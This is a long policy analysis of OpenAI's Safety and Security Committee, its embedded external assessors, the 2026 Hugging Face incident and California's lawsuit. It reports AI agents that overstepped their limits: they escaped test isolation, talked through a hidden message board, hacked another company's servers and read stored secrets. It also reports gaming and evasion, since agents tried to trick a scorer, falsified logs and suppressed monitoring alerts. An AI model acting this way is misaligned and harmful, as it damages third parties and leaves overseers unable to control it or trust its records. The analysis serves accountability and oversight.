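Not For Private Gain thought this showed a worrying gap between OpenAI's commitments and how its leaders see the nonprofit. That is a little unfair to Taylor, who was answering a question about research. The company has the models and engineers, so it makes sense for it to do the safety work. But the nonprofit is supposed to check that work, and a director who thinks of it mainly as a grantmaker may not see why it needs its own engineers and investigators.

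Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the personnel and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, at no cost, under a services agreement. That should make it possible to hire staff for the committee. If the company lent some of its own employees, they would expect to go back to managers whose work they had just examined. It would be better for the committee to choose its own staff and for the company to pay for them.

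The nonprofit could easily afford five engineers and investigators. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, mostly on giving. When the nonprofit announced Christiano's appointment, it wrote that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", but it did not mention staff to help them. Christiano has a great deal of expertise, but he too has another job, in government.

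### The embedded assessors of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced another possible source of independent information in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from four outside organizations would assess its models and safeguards, in most cases from inside the company. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the company had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

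| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves the employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
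| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Two months earlier, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but OpenAI's pilot gives them much less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

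Apollo's arrangement is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the team will see relevant code, data and training results and will be able to query unfinished versions of models.

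OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold evidence just because it looks bad. The exceptions are reasonable, since a company that has just tightened its own access controls shouldn't give six visitors unrestricted access to its research. But OpenAI judges whether an exception applies, and sharing a document about a weak safeguard could easily count as a security risk.

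The limits on conversations may matter more. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. If someone not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An unapproved employee therefore couldn't discuss concerns about her manager with an assessor until OpenAI was involved. OpenAI said assessors can ask to talk to people who are not yet approved, and that there are no industry standards for this kind of work.

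Apollo Research had called for more access in September. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and that outsiders needed the same access as employees. The pilot lets Apollo look at earlier stages of development, which is an improvement. But in December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Nightingale researchers, the pilot's limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

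The other assessments are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for behavior such as deception and manipulation. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thought its work looked more like a contract job for OpenAI than an assessment.

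#### Disputes and reports

OpenAI's protocols for the program cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quoted, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two public reports, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

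If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a meaningful protection because a report full of such notes would embarrass OpenAI, but Apollo still would not have the missing evidence. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine.

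The committee would be an obvious place to take these disputes because its members don't work for management and can see confidential material that Apollo cannot publish. But the terms that Apollo, Transluce and the press have described provide for reports to the public and to OpenAI, and do not mention the committee. Unless the protocols or a private arrangement provide otherwise, the committee could receive the findings from management or read them once they are published.

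That would make the program much less useful to the committee. Apollo's full evidence could help the directors decide whether to hold back a model, but a public report after four months might come too late and have the relevant pages blacked out. The committee could ask for each assessor's unedited findings and a private meeting with the team. If the company refused, the committee could make both a condition of approving the next release.

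Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. Of the announced projects, this would come closest to examining the process that the committee oversees. None of them would check whether too many employees can access the model weights or how quickly analysts respond to a stolen password. On those questions, the committee still depends on Stuckey's department, on auditors and security testers that the company hires, and on any employee willing to speak up.

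## How the committee has used its powers since 2024

The public record of the committee's work is short and mostly concerns model releases. The committee reviewed o1 in 2024, and Kolter has testified that it twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. The only specific security task OpenAI appears to have described publicly is overseeing the investigation of an attack that its models carried out.

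### The o1 review and the two delays

OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed both safety and security criteria for o1. The company did not explain what the security criteria were or whether the committee had asked for changes.

The committee probably did not have its new powers when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September, three days before the board passed the resolution on the committee's authority. Any review before that launch could only have been advisory. OpenAI wrote that the full board had also reviewed the safety assessment, but it did not describe the committee or the board as approving the release, and only the company is on record as deciding to launch o1.

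In a November 2025 Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) published, Kolter said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI systems, not only with threats to human survival. He was describing the committee's remit rather than any particular decision.

Kolter was more specific when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

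Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has affected what OpenAI does, because he gave it under oath. But he chairs the committee, so he had a reason to present it as effective. The quoted passages do not identify the two models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them, so security could have been a reason for both delays, one or neither.

Kolter said the committee "requested" delays, which leaves some doubt about how much of its power it used, since the California memorandum lets it require a halt. Most boards get their way by asking, and a request the company accepts has the same effect as an order. But outsiders do not know what would have happened if the company had refused. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

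The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. If a model has to wait for the committee's final review, an unanswered question delays it, so managers have a good reason to answer quickly and fully. Everyday security has no final review, so a director who asks how many accounts can read the model weights might wait months for an answer without holding up anything the company wants.

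OpenAI has not made public whether the committee reviewed two other decisions that could have come before it. One was OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. The other was the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A watchdog group claimed the same month that the release broke California's AI safety law, which OpenAI disputed.

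### The decisions on Astra

In late summer 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. It also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

The company is on record as making each of these decisions. Not For Private Gain, which reviewed OpenAI's announcements that September, did not identify any part the committee had played. The committee oversees such decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so it may well have discussed Astra at length. It may even have insisted on the pauses, but OpenAI has not credited it with any of them.

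The restart on 28 August would show the most about the committee's authority, because it would show whether the committee's approval right covers training runs. If that right does not cover them, OpenAI could restart its largest run weeks after its models had attacked another company, and tell the committee afterward.

There is a similar question about how Astra works. On 1 September, The Information reported security concerns about a technique that OpenAI used in the model. Not For Private Gain described it as a rumored technique that makes the model smarter and cheaper to run but its behavior harder to monitor, and thought such a choice would be hard to justify after the Hugging Face attack. The rumor may be wrong. If it is right, OpenAI accepted less monitoring in return for a better model, which is the kind of trade-off the committee exists to question. It is not public whether the committee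 had the chance to do so.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The report attributed the decision to OpenAI, and there appears to be no public statement of the committee's role. If the committee demanded the halt, this would be its strongest known use of its power, but managers may have made the decision themselves, leaving the committee nothing to overrule.

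### What staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a better test of security oversight than any model release, because the models involved were in training or under test and no launch was pending. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account of what staff saw. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day.

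The test asked AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, to find and use flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep agents working on different tasks separate, and to keep many of them off the internet. From May onward, some agents found ways to leave one another messages through a software service they shared, and some got online. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack that followed.

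The first message dates from 12 May, the day Kolter testified. Staff came across the activity about two weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | No response on record |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning, which responders traced to agents in the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
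| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Fixes for the known weaknesses were in place | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
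| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and established the connection |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

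The decision not to stop the test on 27 June is somewhat understandable, because the test asked agents to behave like hackers, which gave analysts an innocent explanation for signs of hacking. But the test was supposed to stay inside its own environment, and OpenAI says the responders had already linked the activity to agents using the shared service as a message board.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, which is a sensible response to a software fault, but they had also found that something had taken administrator control of a service the agents used. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

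Staff did not put together what they knew. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and the responders of 27 June knew about it too. Yet OpenAI wrote that neither the message board nor its significance was "apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. OpenAI later admitted that weaknesses in escalating the early warnings had contributed to the incident and that, in hindsight, some of those warnings should have led it to act sooner.

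Critics have described the delay more harshly than the record supports. Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The dates support this, but OpenAI's own security tool raised the alert that led to the discovery, and OpenAI noticed the connection while reviewing files from its own investigation. OpenAI would probably have found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face even without the announcement.

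### What outsiders could check

In an independent study, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board in the days they examined and about 700 had joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on tasks that many of them could not solve.

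The investigators did not examine how OpenAI's staff had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by Redwood's member of the team, lists what the agreement with OpenAI left out, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

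The investigation therefore did not cover the events in May or the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. The public has only OpenAI's account of what staff knew in May and of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave METR free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the engagement. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of its judgments while editing the report, but it stood by its conclusions.

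### The incident against the 2024 measures

The September 2024 recommendations mainly concerned people who might steal information. OpenAI did not promise to contain hundreds of cooperating AI agents, so it would be unfair to judge the measures by that standard. But some of the 2026 failures would also have helped a human intruder, and it is reasonable to judge the measures against those.

#### Separation of systems and credentials

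OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the shared service so that agents could download the software they needed. The credential was not meant to expose anything secret, but it gave agents in supposedly separate environments access to the same service, which they used to communicate and later to reach other systems.

The compromise of 19 July is stronger evidence of weak separation. After getting administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research machines, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a central store. These included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A human intruder with the same access would have found the same store. Least privilege should prevent one break-in from exposing so much, and OpenAI's technical report listed it among the fundamentals that remained as vital as ever.

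In OpenAI's defense, the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which even a careful security department may fail to anticipate. Tighter limits on what employees could see would not have contained the agents. OpenAI's timeline of the incident also includes no theft of model weights, the asset the company had most wanted to protect in 2024.

That defense does not cover OpenAI's promise, in the same 2024 announcement, to keep investing in the security of its research infrastructure, which is what failed. OpenAI may have invested a great deal in it over those two years, but evidently not enough to give each workload its own credential.

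OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it had to shut down. By 23 July staff had reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of models responsible and locked down the weights. Six days later they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. The company evidently lacked a complete list of where its most dangerous models were running, and making one is the first step in segmentation.

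#### Monitoring coverage

Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning during many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not during the tests that led to the attack.

OpenAI switched off other protections for those tests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests would have hidden that. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts a person does not change how the model performs. OpenAI was therefore running its models with the fewest restrictions where it could see the least of their reasoning. That choice is open to criticism even if nobody foresaw the attack.

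Conventional security monitoring did better. It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and staff investigated each one. All three dates fell on weekends, and the 19 July alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. This is modest evidence that OpenAI had the round-the-clock cover it had promised to strengthen. More analysts might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the problem was what staff concluded from the alert.

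METR's findings complicate any plan to rely on monitoring. Agents worked on ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false output. All the cases it saw were small trials, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the records its graders and monitors ultimately use. METR also saw no successful tampering with the original transcripts, but it did not assess OpenAI's monitors.

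#### Speed of response

Staff began stopping the tests for good 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Most of the delay came from their decision, after investigating, to carry on. They moved quickly when they thought they were dealing with an ordinary break-in. They opened an incident on the evening of 5 July, OpenAI's time, and had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours later.

The response on 19 July took about as long, but the results were worse. The alert came at 12:03 Coordinated Universal Time, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read the 956 secrets and took over the machines. The delay may have occurred because few people were on duty on a Sunday morning, or because it took that long to trace account activity back to a test. OpenAI has not explained the delay.

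OpenAI appears to have become faster at reviewing breaches since then, as a person was reviewing the 20 September breach within 18 minutes. The comparison makes the new system look a little better than it is, because by then everyone involved knew what an escaping model looked like.

### The committee's part in the investigation

No published account mentions anyone telling the committee about the observations in May, the 27 June alert, the compromise staff discovered on 5 July or the decision to resume testing. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the teams handling the response in July reported regularly to executive leadership, but did not mention reports to the committee.

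The first dated reference to the committee is from 24 July, when Fortune (2026) quoted what it called a new statement from an OpenAI spokesperson. The spokesperson said OpenAI was conducting a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" and would publish what it learned. The same promise appears in OpenAI (2026), the company's original announcement of 21 July, but OpenAI later updated that page and may have added the sentence then. The committee was therefore involved by 24 July at the latest, four days after the company traced the attack to its own models.

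OpenAI has not explained what this oversight consisted of, so it is unclear whether the committee met the investigators, asked for changes or received a finished report. The summary of 26 August did not mention the committee. The technical report named it only in the closing paragraph, where OpenAI wrote that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes" and described the general roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the committee.

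Outside reviewers left much for the committee to examine. The subjects excluded from OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood closely match a security committee's responsibilities. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, helped validate OpenAI's findings about the break-in, but OpenAI described it as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Because CrowdStrike was working for the company's lawyers, any report it wrote may be confidential.

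The committee should be able to see more than the public can. METR gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. Its directors could have read the private report and questioned the three investigators without the company present. They could also have asked CrowdStrike whether the separation between systems had been adequate before the attack. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they did any of this, and Not For Private Gain doubted that a committee with no known staff had the capacity to do so.

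#### What changed afterward

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and isolated its weights. It then required monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI also began developing software that would end a test automatically if on-call staff did not answer an alert.

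The changes to escalation come closest to addressing the cause of the July failure. OpenAI planned to specify which model behaviors staff must report, which teams must respond, who may stop an activity, and who may approve restarting it. If such rules had existed on 7 July, someone would have had to take responsibility for resuming the tests.

OpenAI made these changes partly because the incident did not fit its categories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, since an intruder had compromised a platform, and only later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Security staff had treated the July compromise as a break-in to repair, while finding out why the agents were doing it was a job for researchers who study model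 behavior.

The committee is one of the few bodies at OpenAI whose remit covers both subjects, so it is odd that the August plan gives it no place in the new escalation process. The plan never requires staff to inform the committee or refer a decision to it. Part-time directors should not hear about every alert, but a rule that the chair be told within a day of any administrator-level compromise of research systems would add very little work. OpenAI may have such a rule in a private document.

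### Whether OpenAI bypassed or failed to inform the committee

On one reading, the committee was irrelevant to the incident. Agents misused OpenAI's systems for two months, staff twice decided that testing could go on, and the only role OpenAI has described for the committee began after the damage. Not For Private Gain quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". An oversight committee should have known about such a pattern, and there is no public sign that it did.

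Management almost certainly did not brief the committee about the message board before 5 July because, by OpenAI's account, the leaders of the incident response did not understand it themselves. The directors could have heard about it only from the team that noticed it in May or the staff who responded on 27 June, through the direct contact with safety and security staff that OpenAI promised in 2024. If that contact was taking place, it did not reveal the problem in time.

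In the 5 July compromise, the leaders did know that something had gained administrator control of a research service. They had two days to tell Kolter before testing resumed, but it is not public whether anyone called him.

It is harder to show that OpenAI's managers bypassed the committee by going ahead without an approval they needed. The restart on 7 July was plainly an action relating to security in model development. But the committee's approval right has to be consistent with its practice before the 2025 restructuring, and nothing public suggests that it used to approve individual tests. If it did not, the managers who resumed testing may have followed the rules, in which case the rules are at fault.

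The other reading is that the public evidence cannot settle any of this. Companies rarely publish what they tell their directors, and OpenAI's August report was mainly about technical lessons, so the fact that it doesn't mention the committee proves little. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems that year, although Not For Private Gain blamed those cases on misconfigured tests and considered OpenAI's the most serious. An attentive committee might have received every relevant report and still not foreseen what the agents would do.

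This more cautious reading is correct but incomplete, and it does not reflect especially well on the committee. If the directors did hear about the compromise on 5 July, they either agreed that testing should resume two days later or did not object in time to prevent it. That would be a failure of judgment by the committee itself, which is worse for its reputation than not having been told. OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty, without helping an attacker, by publishing the date the committee first heard of the compromise and whether anyone asked it about the restart.

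## What is reported about security, by whom and to whom

When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, it promised to publish an update on the recommendations the board adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". OpenAI did so in its September 2024 announcement. The promise covered only that review and did not commit the company or the committee to report again. It also let OpenAI decide how much detail it could publish without compromising security.

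The committee appears never to have published a report, minutes or a progress update of its own. OpenAI wrote the 2024 summary and nearly everything published about the committee since, apart from what members have said in interviews, in a personal statement and in court. OpenAI does not appear to have said which measures in the five areas of 2024 it had finished. The public knows that the committee twice formally asked for a delay only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit.

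### Who reports to whom

OpenAI reports on security, or on risks that overlap with it, in at least seven other ways. The committee writes none of these reports.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | What it covers on security | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The company to the public | Mostly the model's risks and safeguards | Yes |
| Annual mission report | The company to the public | Nothing specific required | Yes, once published |
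| Meetings with California's attorney general | Company executives and some nonprofit directors to his office | Operations and progress toward the mission | No |
| SB 53, published documents | The company to the public | How it protects unreleased weights | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53, confidential reports | The company to California's Office of Emergency Services | The gravest incidents and the risks of models used internally | Only as anonymized totals |
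| EU code of practice | The company to the EU's AI Office | Security measures and serious breaches | Summaries at most |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, and a committee of the board | Internal controls | Unclear |

The system card for a major model may describe security controls, especially if OpenAI rates the model High. But companies publish system cards when they release models, so a company that weakens its access rules between releases has no card due in which to report the change.

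#### The mission report and the meetings

Paragraph 17 of the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of two paragraphs on reporting, requires the company to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The paragraph does not mention security or the committee. The company could report only on medical research and free access to ChatGPT and still argue that it had complied.

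The first report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The company had published nothing by early September, according to Not For Private Gain. News coverage of California's lawsuit in mid-November does not mention a report either, though reporters had little reason to bring it up.

The campaign listed eight topics for the report, and four of them concern the committee's work:

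- which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions
- when and how the committee has used its powers
- what money, staff and technology the company has given it
- how it learned of incidents, and what it did about them

The campaign wanted numbers on staff and money so that readers could track them from year to year. These requests are modest, since OpenAI could answer all four without describing any of its defenses.

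Paragraph 18 requires senior people from the company to be available for private meetings with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must help set an agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress". The paragraph does not include the Safety and Security Committee, so the office could hold every required meeting without hearing from Kolter. Not For Private Gain found that nothing about the timing or content of the meetings is public.

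The attorney general may also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. His office would have to pay for a security specialist to examine OpenAI's access records.

#### SB 53 and the EU code

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that within six weeks a watchdog had used the law to challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Whether or not the watchdog was right, the law gave outsiders a legal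 standard for judging a release, which the 2024 recommendations had not done.

The law lets a developer redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 is much weaker on security incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the theft to the state. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the behavior demonstrates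 a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that most of its 2026 incidents did not meet these conditions.

Developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries cover conditions closer to those that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the office keeps them confidential. From 2027, the office is due to publish anonymized information about incidents, which is unlikely to identify OpenAI.

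The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, goes further. Developers of the most powerful models agree to describe their security measures to the European Commission's AI Office and to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. European officials should therefore hear about the theft in the example above, even though Californian officials might not. The code also expects a developer to make a suitable body, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing the risks. Developers need only publish summaries, and only where these would help reduce the risks.

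#### The White House accord

OpenAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with five other technology companies. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check security between releases, which none of the other channels does regularly. But the accord is voluntary, and it is unclear whether the auditor's findings will be public.

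It is also unclear which OpenAI committee will receive the auditor's reports. The Safety and Security Committee covers security, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board. The memorandum provides for an Audit & Risk Committee on the company's board, although Not For Private Gain could not confirm that it exists. If the auditor reported to that committee, Kolter could still observe its meetings under paragraph 10. He is also entitled to any additional information on AI safety and security that the company's board receives, but the rest of the Safety and Security Committee would have to rely on him to pass it on.

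### California's lawsuit

California used its legal powers to get information that these channels had not provided. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September 2026 his office served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company and the nonprofit on 16 November.

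Other states had even less information. The Coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that its failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States". The letter described the test "based on public reporting". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, when the company had been testing it internally. Early, factual reporting might have prevented that mistake.

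#### The claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

The first claim in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The state says OpenAI in fact broke its internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered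 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack, which supports the allegation about monitoring. Whether the public statements were deceptive depends on their exact words, which the opening of the complaint paraphrases. A claim of "constant oversight" of every test would have been false, but a claim of "robust monitoring" is harder to disprove because OpenAI did monitor many of its largest training runs.

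The complaint is less fair in saying that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, since this leaves out the alert that OpenAI's security tool raised on 19 July.

#### The 80 incidents

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

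IBTimes UK noted that the 80 incidents were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" makes the others sound similar. The opening of the complaint does not define losing control, so an agent that opened a forbidden web page might count. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). At least one other was serious, though. The state says an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

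OpenAI evidently keeps a count of incidents, or could produce one when officials asked. It is not public whether the committee saw the figure before the attorney general did. If it did, it could have published the figure sorted by severity, which would have given readers a better idea of what the 80 incidents were.

#### The dispute over cooperation

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also says OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". NPR also reports an accusation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

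Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied stonewalling and said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times. He said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also told the Associated Press that, since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions.

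Both accounts of the briefings could be true, because a company can hold many briefings and still refuse to hand over documents. Paragraph 18 is weak on this point because it requires OpenAI's executives to meet and inform officials but does not mention records. The attorney general's office needed a subpoena to demand them, and it is still not satisfied with what it received.

#### The committee's place in the case

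The complaint's first eight paragraphs do not mention the committee, and neither does the coverage by NPR, the Associated Press or the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. But the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which is a defendant. The state could reasonably ask what the nonprofit knew about the testing before July, and the answer would be largely in the committee's papers.

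The lawsuit may therefore reveal more about the committee than any report has. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and that discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautioned that a settlement before trial could prevent this. Courts also let companies keep sensitive evidence sealed, and OpenAI's lawyers could claim that some of the committee's papers are confidential legal advice.

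The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement could produce a much larger total. SB 53 allows much larger fines, but the first page of the complaint does not list it among the statutes. The state could still invoke it through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

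Six days after the filing, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta had repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter. No court had ruled on either claim.

### Whether publishing security detail helps attackers

OpenAI has a good reason to keep some security details secret. Intruders could use a list of systems that do not send logs to the security team to decide where to start. If they knew that an alert fires when an account copies 200 gigabytes, they would copy less. They could also combine details that look harmless on their own, such as an administrator's name and the hours of the night shift.

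Most of the information the public would need is much less specific. If OpenAI wrote that 96 percent of its research systems sent logs to the security team, an intruder would learn that some did not, but not which ones. He would learn nothing useful from the number of plans the committee had refused.

OpenAI's own conduct also weakens the case for secrecy. In August 2026 it published a detailed timeline of the compromise of its systems, including how many secrets the agents had read and which monitoring it had not been running. It later published how quickly it had detected and reviewed the September breach. It evidently decided that it could release such information safely after fixing the weaknesses. The committee could apply the same rule:

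| Information | What to publish | What to give the committee only |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | The percentage of research systems and of model tests covered | Which systems are not covered |
| Audits and simulated attacks | Scope, date, number of serious findings, number overdue | Descriptions of weaknesses that remain open |
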